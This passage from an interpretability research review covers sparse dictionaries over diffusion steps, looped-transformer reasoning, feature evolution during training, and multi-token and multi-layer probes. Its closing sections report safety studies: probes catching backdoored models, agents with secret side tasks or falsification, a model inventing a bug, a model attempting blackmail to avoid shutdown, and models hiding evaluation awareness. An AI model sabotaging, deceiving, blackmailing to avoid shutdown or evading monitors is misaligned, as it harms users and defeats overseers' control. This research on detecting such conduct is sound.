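| Dictionary | One feature covers all steps | Switch located, all features | Switch located, best five features | Variance explained, activations | Variance explained, residuals |
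|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each step, trained on residuals | No | 63% | 42% | 44% | 33% |
| Shared by all steps | Yes | 35% | 32% | 53% | 20% |
| Whole trajectories, raw activations | Yes | 31% | 33% | 58% | 18% |
| Whole trajectories, residuals | Yes | 45% | 40% | 47% | 31% |

When all features are available, the separate dictionaries have a built-in advantage because each of their features belongs to one step, so identifying which features changed also identifies when. With only five features, the residualised dictionary did about as well as the separate ones, and it can also be used to track a feature through the whole process. However, it reconstructs the raw activations less accurately.

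By Yeung and colleagues' measure, 64% of its features acted mainly at one transition between steps, compared with 4% for the dictionary trained on raw trajectories. Part of this gap comes from using the same linear rule for training and measuring. With plain differences between steps instead, the figures were 59% and 37%.

One of the late features responds most strongly to necklaces on display busts. In its top example, the match between the feature and the activations grows over the last sampled steps and peaks at the final step, on the necklace and the bust.

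The method also worked on a diffusion transformer, where the researchers switched the requested image class at one of three steps. With the best five features, the residualised dictionary located 62% of the switches, compared with 54% for an SAE modelled on TIDE, but the two tied once the researchers removed the overall size of the change in the coefficients. With all features, the dictionary located 80% and the SAE 51%, and removing the size of the change didn't close that gap.

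### A horse in a dictionary shared over blocks and steps

Lei and Yao extend the dictionary across blocks as well as denoising steps. Their SharedSAE uses the same 10,240 features for four blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL, a larger image model. A small adapter adjusts the input from each block, and learned offsets make each feature easier or harder to activate at different steps.

The shared dictionary has 28.1 million weights, compared with 104.9 million for four separate SAEs. It also left 40% of the variance unexplained, against 49% for the separate SAEs. However, the separate SAEs came from a version of the model that generates an image in one step, and Lei and Yao tested them in that setting. Because the two percentages were measured on different activations, they don't show that sharing improves reconstruction.

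Sharing also has drawbacks. The features selected for a concept varied more between random seeds with SharedSAE (average overlap 0.53) than with the separate SAEs (0.74). Lei and Yao suggest that random variation builds up over 50 steps. Styles such as cyberpunk were hard to locate because they were spread over many features.

When Lei and Yao traced the concept "horse", a prominent feature in an early block was active at the start of denoising and then faded. A feature in a later block became active afterwards. They found the same pattern for trains, benches and airplanes, and interpret it as the concept moving through the network during generation.

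The dictionary's design could produce some of this handover. Each SharedSAE feature has the same output direction at every block and step, so if the network's direction for "horse" changes, the concept has to pass from one feature to another, even if its role stays the same. A residualised feature can change direction over time, but Yeung and colleagues' dictionary covers only one block. Neither design yet follows a concept whose direction changes across both blocks and time.

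### Huginn's intermediate answers

Each pass through a looped transformer's block updates the state:

s(k+1) = F(s(k), e)

Here s(k) is the state after k loops and e is the encoded input. Some models feed e into every loop, others only into the first. Huginn-3.5B has two layers before the loop, four inside it and two after it (the coda). With 16 loops, it performs 68 layers of computation using the weights of only eight layers.

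Such a model might reason step by step in its internal state instead of in written text. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang et al., 2025) looked for signs of this in Huginn using the logit lens and a "coda lens", which passes the state through the coda before applying the output matrix.

The two lenses gave contradictory readings. After the fourth layer of the loop, the logit lens produced words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens produced digits. After the first layer, the logit lens produced mostly digits, while the coda lens produced general words such as "answer". An analyst's conclusion about whether Huginn was working with numbers could therefore depend on which lens and layer they used.

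Lu and colleagues then tracked the ranks of intermediate and final answers, using a suitable layer for each lens. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, the intermediate answer is 6 and the final answer is 7. If Huginn worked through the steps in order, 6 should rise in rank before 7. Across 67 questions that the model answered correctly, both answers rose quickly in the first few loops, with the final answer ranked higher. In most examples, the order reversed around the sixth loop. This might mean the model was revising its answer, but they didn't test that.

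Extra loops also barely improved accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without written reasoning, Huginn scored 3.1% with 4 loops, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256. With written reasoning, it scored 24.9% under strict marking.

These results don't rule out internal reasoning, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. Huginn answered only 19% of the arithmetic questions correctly, so there may have been little successful reasoning to find. All 67 questions had single-digit answers, so Huginn may have guessed some of them correctly. Averaging ranks over questions could also hide a sequence of steps that happened at different loops in different questions.

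### Fixed points and cycles

If Huginn's loop settles into a cycle, that would explain the jumps between its layers. Suppose layer A halves a number and adds 3, and layer B subtracts 1. From any starting number, repeating the two brings the value after A closer to 5 and the value after B closer to 4. Each layer's output approaches its own fixed point, so the value still changes from layer to layer after the loop as a whole has converged. A lens that works at one of these points may fail at the other.

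*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested for such cycles by measuring how far each layer's activation was from its value at the 128th loop. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama with an added loop converged quickly, but Ouro kept drifting.

Feeding the input into every loop helps a model converge. If the linear part of the update is

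s(k+1) = As(k) + Be

then differences between states shrink only if all the eigenvalues of A have a magnitude below 1, as in the fixed-point analysis of recurrent networks. In the looped Llama, the largest was 0.48. On the linear part alone, a displacement in the slowest direction would shrink to less than 0.1% of its size after ten loops. This analysis doesn't apply to Huginn or Ouro, which rescale the state as they go.

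In models that converge, the layer number regains some of its meaning. Each layer's attention pattern is most similar to its own pattern in other loops. In several of the models, each loop also resembles a complete pass through an ordinary transformer. Probes for the answers to multiple-choice questions work best in the middle of the loop, and the logit lens works best towards the end. Huginn is a partial exception, since its attention doesn't spread over tokens as it does in any ordinary model Blayney and colleagues examined.

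Convergence also affects what happens when a model runs for more loops than it did in training. Blayney and colleagues trained small models with at most 16 loops and controlled how much of the state carried over each loop. With a carry-over factor of 0.25, the models remained stable for up to 128 loops. With a factor of 1, the state kept growing and predictions became worse beyond the trained range. But once a state has stopped changing, further loops can't add reasoning steps, which may be why Huginn's accuracy levelled off.

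### Different operations with the same weights

A layer that keeps the same general role can still do different things on different loops. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained small looped transformers to follow eight links through a graph, rewarding only the final answer. When they read out a prediction after each loop, some walks advanced mainly one node per loop and others mainly two. The walks stayed at the final node once they reached it.

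To find out what determines the step size, they froze the block and trained a linear map that adjusts the state just before an extra loop. One map made the loop advance by one node in 99.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% without the map. Another made it advance by two nodes in 98.2% of cases. The maps act on each token separately, so they can't look up the next node. The block must therefore already be able to perform both operations, and the incoming state determines which one it performs. This control weakened with repetition, and accuracy with the one-node map was only 56% by the third extra loop.

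Attention accounts for part of the selection. Copying only the attention patterns from runs with the one-node map into runs without it raised accuracy from 39% to 62%, and the reverse swap lowered it from 99.7% to 68%. In Ouro-2.6B, which Wu and colleagues lightly fine-tuned to track a letter as it passes between people, copying the patterns of 16 attention heads raised the number of correct answers from 0 without steering to 248 out of 256.

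These findings are compatible with the repeated stages that Blayney and colleagues found. Their attention score measures how widely a layer spreads its attention, not which tokens it selects, so two loops can score the same while following different links. A walk that reaches its destination and stays there is also close to a fixed point.

### Reasoning in latent tokens

Another kind of model loops over token positions instead of depth. Coconut and CODI use the final-layer activation at one position as the input at the next, without converting it into a word. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) trained GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B with each method, using six of these "latent tokens" per question.

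They first checked whether the latent tokens mattered by cutting the sequence of tokens short. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent tokens. Earlier work had suggested that models used the tokens to search several paths through such puzzles in parallel. The models may still do some of this searching, but they don't need it to answer.

On arithmetic problems, the models did need at least some of the tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe read the ten highest-ranked words at each position and searched for a complete known solution in the right order. For a question about the total time someone spent on 3 crosswords of 10 minutes and 8 sudokus of 5 minutes, they found 30, then 40, then 70. This kind of search recovered a full solution for up to 65% of correct answers in the lowest-scoring model and up to 93% in the highest. It recovered one less often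 for incorrect answers.

With ten words per position, some matches can be accidental, especially for small numbers. A second method addresses this by proposing a step, changing the numbers in the question, and checking whether the readings change as expected. It verified a solution for most correct answers but only a minority of incorrect ones.

Coconut and CODI are easier to interpret than Huginn for at least two reasons. Both learned from written solutions, and Coconut's training replaced the written steps with latent tokens one at a time. Their latent tokens also come from the final layer, which the output matrix is meant to decode. The lens's success here is therefore weak evidence about how well it would work on a model that loops over depth and learned mainly from general text.

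### Absent reasoning or unreadable reasoning?

A lens can miss a model's intermediate answers even when the model has clearly combined several facts. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, trained a looped transformer with 30 million parameters on 2,000 artificial facts and tested it on 340 new questions that required one to ten steps. The correct answer reached the top of the readout in 334 of them. The median number of loops this took rose from 1 to 4 as the questions required more steps, but the intermediate answers never appeared. The readout alone can't show whether the model represented each intermediate answer in another form or used a shortcut.

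Probes can help separate these possibilities. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained looped models to follow links around a circle of 16 nodes, where every intermediate node is known. In most training runs of a model with a four-layer block and eight loops, linear probes could decode the successive nodes in order, forming a "staircase" over the loops. The logit lens showed every node in only one run for each number of loops. In the other runs, relying on the lens alone would have missed steps that probes could decode.

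The staircase can have more than one step per loop. On walks of eight links, a model with 16 loops advanced about one node per loop in two of the three runs examined, while a model with four loops made several moves per loop. Looking for exactly one step per loop could therefore produce another false negative.

Sesodia and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the information the probes detect. They took the state from a run with the same circle but a different starting node and copied it into the original run. From the second loop onwards in two runs, and from the sixth in a third, the model always gave the answer to the other run's question. This shows that the copied state determines the answer, but not that the current node is the part that matters. A stricter test copied the state from a run with a different circle. If the state mainly records the current node, the model should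 continue from that node along the original run's circle. It did so in only one of five runs of the model with eight loops, and in none with 16.

Sesodia and colleagues suggest that Lu and colleagues may have got a negative result on Huginn partly because they used lenses and trained no probes. Differences in training may explain the rest. Huginn was trained with a varying number of loops, while each small model had a fixed number and a task with a correct intermediate answer at every step.

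A more decisive test would start with multi-step questions that Huginn answers reliably and check that its accuracy drops when it runs fewer loops. Researchers could then train probes for the intermediate answers at every layer and loop, with random labels as a control, and swap the activations that carry those answers between questions. For 2 × 3 + 1, if replacing the activations for the intermediate answer 6 with those for 8 changed the final answer from 7 to 9, the reasoning would be present whether or not a lens could read it. If probes and swaps both failed, a shortcut would be more likely, although the model might still represent the intermediate answers in a form that linear probes can't read.

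## What does following a network through training add?

An analyst can't tell from a network's final checkpoint alone when a mechanism formed, whether it replaced an earlier one, or whether its directions were still changing when training stopped.

A feature's history may matter even when features look alike at the end of training. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained SAEs on seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. In each model, they compared about 50 features that had stayed stable through most of training with a similar number of equally broad features that had not. Removing the stable features from Pythia-410M raised its prediction loss by 0.52, compared with 0.14 for the others. In Pythia-160M, the increases were 0.90 and 0.57, with overlapping confidence intervals. The difference could also arise because SAEs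 find important features more reliably, which would make those features look longer-lived than they are.

### Matching features between checkpoints

Features need matching between checkpoints for the same reasons as between layers. Stecher and colleagues matched features after training the dictionaries, by how closely the features' activity agreed over 20,000 tokens. Two other methods train the dictionaries so that their features correspond from the start.

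*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAE-Track, which starts each SAE from the weights of the previous checkpoint's SAE. A feature can then keep the same number as it develops, and every SAE after the first needs less than a twentieth of the usual training steps. The method relies on activations changing little between checkpoints. Xu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, one small weight update changes activations only slightly, but most of Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 updates apart. Inheriting weights could also make features look more continuous than they are, although Xu and colleagues concluded from a control experiment that this didn't explain their results.

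In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders over checkpoints rather than layers, and measured a feature's strength at each checkpoint by the length of its vector. Because the training penalty can hide weak features, they checked these lengths by training probes at each checkpoint to detect when a feature was active. The probes made smaller errors where the vector was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between error and length. Vector length is therefore a reasonable guide to a feature's strength, but a less reliable guide to the exact step at which the feature first appears.

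A crosscoder takes more compute to train as the number of checkpoints grows. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) covered only two or three checkpoints at a time, which they chose by looking for changes in the model's activations or its accuracy on grammar tests.

| Study | Models | Checkpoints | How features correspond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Pythia and GPT-2, 124 million to 1.4 billion parameters | Long series, up to the final checkpoint | Each SAE starts from the previous one |
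| Ge and colleagues | Pythia-160M and 6.9B | 32, from step 0 to step 143,000 | One crosscoder per model |
| Bayazit and colleagues | Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, about 1 billion parameters each | Pairs and triplets | One crosscoder per pair or triplet |
| Stecher and colleagues | Pythia-160M and 410M | 7, from step 0 to step 143,000 | Separate SAEs, matched afterwards |

### Which features form first and which persist

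Xu and colleagues found that features for single tokens, such as "century", existed from the first checkpoint. Features for concepts formed later, for instance one that responds to both "authentication" and "getRole()". The early token features don't require learning, because even a network with random weights gives every occurrence of "century" the same embedding, so its activations for that word are already somewhat alike.

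To measure how a feature forms, they took the 25 examples that activate it most at the final checkpoint and went back to the activations for those examples at each earlier one:

progress = average similarity among the 25 activations − average similarity among random activations

For most features, this measure rose gradually. Ge and colleagues found both gradual and abrupt growth, and *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) reports clear thresholds in training time and model size. The disagreement may partly come from how researchers display the results. Xu and colleagues plot training steps on a logarithmic scale, where steps 500 to 5,000 take up about a fifth of the axis, although they cover only 3% of Pythia's training.

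In the crosscoders, features present at random initialisation weakened over training, and most others began to form around step 1,000. Before then, the model mainly learned how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur. Most of the new features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the 66% maximum for a feature that forms at step 1,000, since 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before that step.

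More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing. Timing differed more clearly between specific types of feature. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

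Bayazit and colleagues asked when each feature matters for a task. They estimated the effect of removing the feature at each checkpoint, then calculated each checkpoint's share by dividing the size of that effect by the total over all the checkpoints. In Pythia 1B, a feature for the singular noun "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training. A feature for prepositions had nearly all of its effect at the last checkpoint.

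The model's accuracy on subject–verb agreement passed 90% by 4 billion tokens and stayed roughly level afterwards. The features behind it kept changing, which accuracy alone would not have revealed. In the multilingual model BLOOM, many early features worked in only one language, and later features were more often shared, especially between languages in Latin script. These results depend on the choice of checkpoints, and the effects are estimated from gradients.

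### Meaning settles before direction

Xu and colleagues observed that a feature's direction can keep drifting after its meaning has stabilised. Ge and colleagues found that most directions turned sharply around step 1,000, becoming nearly perpendicular to what they had been, and then rotated more slowly.

To measure how much this drift matters, Stecher and colleagues replaced the directions of long-lived features in the finished Pythia-160M with those from step 1,000. The loss rose by 0.96, slightly more than when they removed the features. Some of the increase could come from differences between the two SAEs rather than changes in the model. Still, all three studies suggest that a probe or steering direction from one checkpoint needs retesting after further training, even if the model still represents the same concept.

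### A network that suddenly learns to add

Some networks memorise their training examples and only much later, quite abruptly, begin to answer new ones correctly, which is called grokking. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies this in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where 100 + 20 is 7 because the count starts again at 0 after 112.

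The trained network represents numbers as rotations. On a circle with 113 positions, 100 is 100/113 of a turn and 20 is 20/113. Together they make one full turn plus 7/113, which is the position of 7. For inputs a and b, the network scores each possible answer c by adding up terms of the form

cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/113

Each term is largest when c is the right answer. But with k = 1, the term is 1 for the right answer and 0.998 for the numbers on either side, so the network combines several values of k, its "key frequencies". Removing the key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved performance.

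Nanda and colleagues used the key frequencies to define two progress measures:

- Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies remain. It falls as the rotation method improves.
- Excluded loss is the loss when the key frequencies are missing. On the training examples, it rises as the network relies less on memorised answers.

Both measures improved continuously before the network began to generalise. Suppose that, for a new sum, the rotation method adds 2 to the score of the right answer and leftover memorisation adds 3 to the score of a wrong one, so the network gets the sum wrong. If the contributions later change to 4 and 1, it gets the sum right. Test accuracy changes only when one contribution overtakes the other, but restricted loss improves throughout because it leaves out most of the memorised part. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) summarises the result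 similarly, saying that the jump comes during a final "cleanup" phase, after the components responsible for it have formed.

The researchers could define these measures only because they had worked out the finished network's algorithm, so the measures explain the jump in hindsight and would not have predicted it during a first training run. Xu and colleagues' measure has the same limitation because it uses examples selected at the final checkpoint. It also misses any feature that formed and disappeared before then.

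Stecher and colleagues came closer to a forecast by using a simple classifier to predict, from a feature's activity at step 1,000, whether the feature would be long-lived. The classifier's AUROC was 0.80 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger. But it learned from the outcomes of the same training runs, so it still needs to be tested on a new run.

Modular addition is a poor model of language-model training in other ways too. It has one exact solution, and the network is trained repeatedly on the same small set of examples. A language model learns many overlapping skills from text that mostly appears once or a few times in training, so it has less opportunity to memorise everything first. The example shows that a sudden change in behaviour can have a gradual internal cause, but it doesn't show how often this happens in language models.

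### A stable capability with changing components

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed how Pythia models perform four simple tasks over 300 billion tokens of training. One task is to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". At the end of training, Pythia-160M does this in three steps:

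1. Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. Others use this information to direct attention away from "John".
3. "Name-mover" heads copy "Mary" to the output, while another group lowers the score of the repeated name.

The heads that perform these steps changed during training. Head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over the role, and the model's performance stayed stable.

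Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed too. For each step, they measured the effect of removing the heads responsible and divided it by the effect of removing every head that could have played the same part. The resulting scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. They didn't shift dramatically when heads swapped roles, in Pythia-160M or in larger models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. However, the scores measure the algorithm found at the end of training, so they could miss a second method working alongside it. More complex tasks may also allow a wider range of algorithms.

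The statement "head 6 in layer 4 copies the name" was true for only about 9% of training, while "the model finds the repeated name and copies the other one" remained true from the time the circuit formed. An explanation checked at one checkpoint is therefore more likely to still be true after further training if it describes the steps of a computation rather than the components that carry them out. Anyone who wants to monitor or edit those components needs to identify them again in the updated model.

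The level of description also affects when a mechanism seems to form. Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads emerge soon after 2 billion tokens (around step 1,000) in most models. Ge and colleagues' induction features mostly appear at least ten times as far into training. A general copying mechanism may form first, followed by features for more specific continuations, but neither group tested this.

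Conversely, a feature can survive while the capability is lost. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen when a network learns a second task. If a feature rotates but later layers still read along its old direction, they can miss it. Realigning the later layers can restore performance, provided the feature hasn't come to overlap with others.

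### Tracing one decision back to training

Checkpoints can also help explain a single decision. Pfahler and Morik (2022), in *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process*, stored every weight update of an image classifier. If a layer's weight matrix W is the sum of updates Δ(1) to Δ(T), and h is the activation from the layer below, then

Wh = Δ(1)h + Δ(2)h + … + Δ(T)h

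The influence of update t is the dot product of its contribution, Δ(t)h, with the total, Wh. For example, if three updates contribute (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, −1), the total is (3, 0) and their influences are 6, 3 and 0. Adding up the influences of all the updates from one training image, or from one class, gives an explanation such as "the network predicts a frog mainly because of what it learned from pictures of frogs".

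Networks usually learn from batches that mix images of different classes, which makes it hard to attribute an update to one class. Pfahler and Morik therefore drew each batch from a single class, adding a few images from every class only to keep the network's internal scaling stable. Their network reached 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Explanations from later layers were more class-specific than those from earlier layers.

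The method requires preparation before training, so an analyst can't apply it to a network someone else has already trained. The formula also omits the random starting weights, and it applies old updates to the activation h that the finished network produces, although the lower layers were different when those updates occurred. The influences therefore describe how past updates contribute to the present representation, not exactly what the network learned from each image at the time.

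### Features during reinforcement learning

Language models often go through reinforcement learning after their initial training, for instance on maths problems whose answers a program can check. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) followed features through this stage with a Temporal SAE, which favours features that stay active over neighbouring tokens. The researchers trained the SAE once, on layer 16 of a model after 58 training steps, and applied it unchanged to models trained on easy, medium or hard problems.

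They looked for features that became more closely associated with reasoning words when the model trained on problems of one difficulty level but not the others. Hard problems produced 35 such features, compared with 5 for easy problems and 4 for medium ones. Yet training on hard problems worked worst. The resulting model scored 65.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 72.2% after training on problems of every difficulty. Hard problems often weakened existing reasoning features and strengthened superficial ones, such as a feature for subscripts in formulas.

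One fixed dictionary avoids the matching problem, but it can detect only directions that were useful in the model it was trained on. A feature that exists only after training on hard problems could be missing from the counts, and a feature that only rotated could seem to have weakened.

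## Does using several layers or steps improve detection and steering?

Developers can use probes to monitor a running language model for deception, factual errors or dangerous requests. Reading more tokens often improves detection a great deal, especially when the relevant passage could be anywhere in a long text. Reading more layers usually adds a few percentage points at most. Steering at one layer can work as well as steering at several.

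### Combining scores over tokens

A linear probe gives each token a score, s(t) = w · h(t) + b. There are several common ways to turn these into one score for a text of T tokens:

- Last token: s(T) alone.
- Mean: (1/T) Σ s(t).
- Maximum: the largest s(t).
- Rolling mean: the highest average over any window of, say, ten neighbouring tokens.
- Attention: Σ a(t) s(t), with weights a(t) = exp(q · h(t)) / Σⱼ exp(q · h(j)). Training learns the vector q, which decides how much each token counts.

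Suppose ordinary tokens score 0, and ten consecutive tokens in a request for help with a cyberattack score 8. The attention probe gives each of those ten tokens 20 times the weight of an ordinary one. If one stray token in a harmless text also scores 8, it gets the same relative weight.

| Text | Mean | Attention | Maximum | Rolling mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in 100 tokens | 0.8 | 5.5 | 8 | 8 |
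| Attack in 1,000 tokens | 0.08 | 1.3 | 8 | 8 |
| Attack in 100,000 tokens | 0.0008 | 0.016 | 8 | 8 |
| Harmless text of 1,000 tokens | 0.008 | 0.16 | 8 | 0.8 |

With an alarm threshold of 2, the mean misses all three attacks, and attention detects only the one in the shortest text. The maximum detects all three but also flags the harmless text. The rolling mean classifies all four texts correctly, but it would fail if the attack were a single word.

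### Where the evidence is in the text

In 2024, Hadas Orgad and colleagues reported that signals of a model's errors are concentrated at the tokens that state its answer. For other properties, the evidence is spread across more tokens. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations in which a model's reply could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Their probes read layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. The best probes combined tokens using attention, the mean, or a version of the mean that favours high-scoring tokens, while probes that used only the last token did consistently poorly. They explain that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

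Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that the best probe depends on the behaviour. On high-stakes conversations, their best mean probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.774, compared with 0.687 for the better of two last-token probes. For sycophancy, defined here as agreeing with a user's false claim about arithmetic, a last-token probe came first with 0.879 and the mean probes came last. The replies followed a template and differed mainly in the final words, so averaging diluted the difference. The attention probe stayed close to the best because it could learn which tokens to weight. In one example, it put 38% of its weight on the token that repeated the user's answer.

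### Attacks hidden in very long inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on shorter prompts, then hid harmful requests in inputs of up to about a million tokens, mostly computer code.

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
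|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum, with 20 scores per token | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling mean with attention | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The researchers set the alarm thresholds on shorter texts, so the mean and attention probes might have detected more attacks with a lower threshold for long inputs.

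Taking the maximum score raises more false alarms because every token is another chance for an error. If a probe wrongly flags one token in 10,000 and the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm is about 10% in a text of 1,000 tokens and 63% in one of 10,000. Real errors cluster, which lowers these figures, but giving each token 20 scores adds many more chances for error.

Training on long inputs also solved the problem, but it took 22 times the resources. If a layer's activations have 4,096 entries per token, stored at two bytes each, a million-token input takes up about 8 gigabytes at one layer and about 260 gigabytes across 32 layers. Running a trained probe adds little computation by comparison, because the model computes the activations anyway.

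### Combining layers

*Evaluation without Generation* (2026) describes several ways to combine layers. Concatenation joins their activations into one long vector for a single classifier. Voting trains a classifier at each layer and averages the predicted probabilities, with equal or learned weights. Stacking trains another classifier on those probabilities. On three image-generation models, the differences between these methods were marginal.

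A simple formula suggests how much to expect from averaging. Suppose L layers carry an equally strong signal, and their errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ. The variance of the average's error is then

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/L]

If ρ is 0.8, the signal-to-noise ratio rises by about 9% with five layers and 11% with 32. Most of the gain therefore comes from the first few layers added, and including layers with a weak signal can cancel any further gain.

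*HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the single layer that did best on the training data with an average of the scores from every layer, using six language models and three datasets of true and false statements. Averaging did better in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.55 to 5.15 AUROC points, and raised the mean AUROC from 87.5 to 89.7.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found a much smaller benefit on three models and three other datasets:

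| Layers used | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average of the five best layers | 0.954 |
| Best single layer, chosen with hindsight | 0.952 |
| Average of all layers | 0.944 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Learned attention over layers | 0.928 |

The baselines probably explain part of the disagreement. Each of Guo and colleagues' probes used one attention head, which holds only part of a layer's information, so combining layers had more to add. Lee and colleagues used each layer's full activation and compared the average with a layer that an analyst could not have identified in advance. The practical advantage of their method is that it picks its five layers from the training data, so nobody has to guess the best layer. The whole procedure takes about 35 seconds.

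Learning a separate weight for each layer risks overfitting. The standard method used by Guo and colleagues requires estimating how every pair of layers varies together, which is 528 numbers for a 32-layer model. With all the training data, its AUROC was within 0.72 points of the plain average's. With a sixteenth of the data, it was worse than the plain average in every case, by up to 9.2 points.

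### Detecting deception and sabotage

The strongest result for a single point comes from models trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears in their input. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic detected, with an AUROC above 99%, when such models were about to misbehave. This may be an easy case, because training had repeatedly paired a trigger with one kind of behaviour, which probably produced an unusually clear signal. A probe could also succeed by detecting the trigger rather than any intention to deceive.

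Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested probes on agents that secretly pursued a second task while doing the one the user requested. After each agent action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". All the probes used up to six layers. Two kinds read only the last token, and two read the whole final exchange.

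On Kimi K3, the probes that read many tokens had an AUROC of 0.98. The last-token probes scored 0.89 if they were linear and 0.94 if they were small neural networks, so a more flexible probe closed more than half of the gap without any extra tokens. On the other large models, all four kinds of probe were within 0.05 of each other. The inserted question may explain this by leading the model to gather the relevant information at the end. The comparison didn't include a single-layer probe, so it can't show whether six layers were better than one.

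A probe with a high AUROC can also miss most cases when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe at one layer of GLM-4.7-Flash detected falsification by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the limit was 1%. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 100 of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, it would flag 43 of them, along with about 1,000 harmless ones. The researchers therefore suggest using probes as a first filter and sending uncertain cases to a monitor that needs more compute.

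### Lens readings in safety audits

The Jacobian lens can reveal concepts that an auditor had not thought to look for. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied it across layers and token positions in audits of Claude models. In one case, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and switched to inventing one. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the switch happened and "fake" on the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. An auditor who read only the last token could have missed both.

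In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had access to emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. As the model processed the emails about the affair, the readings included "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". To find out whether suspicion of a test affected its behaviour, the researchers removed the directions for 28 such words across the middle layers at every token. The share of responses that mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Some of the directions, such as the one for "fake", could also represent dishonesty more generally, so the intervention may have removed more than the suspicion.

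Readings like these are easy to over-interpret. Taking the top ten words at each of 20 layers for 1,000 tokens gives 200,000 entries, and a few will look suspicious by chance. A fair test needs a score fixed in advance and cases where the answer is known.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol "§" to its response whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. This gave them cases with known answers, and they tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations. The best lens score, averaged over layers 24 to 58, had a median AUROC of 0.717 on four datasets. The best probe reached 0.661, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.632. On one dataset, none of the three did clearly better than chance.

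Even 0.717 is probably optimistic, because the researchers tried 22 lens scores at 11 positions and reported the best combination. But the symbol is an imperfect label. It appeared in 99.7% of responses to MMLU's multiple-choice questions but only 5% of responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests used for safety testing. It seems to follow the format of exam questions more than suspicion about a user's motives, so a lens that correctly detected such suspicion could get a lower score. The result shows that the lens can't yet be relied on to classify every prompt, but it doesn't refute the individual findings from the Claude audits.

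### Steering at one layer or several

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), a single direction at one layer beat every other activation-based method, including one that changes several layers, in all 12 tests. A well-chosen direction can therefore matter more than the number of layers. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) used steered models to write training examples for a safety classifier. The best classifier had almost the same AUROC with one-layer steering (0.692) as with all-layer steering (0.697).

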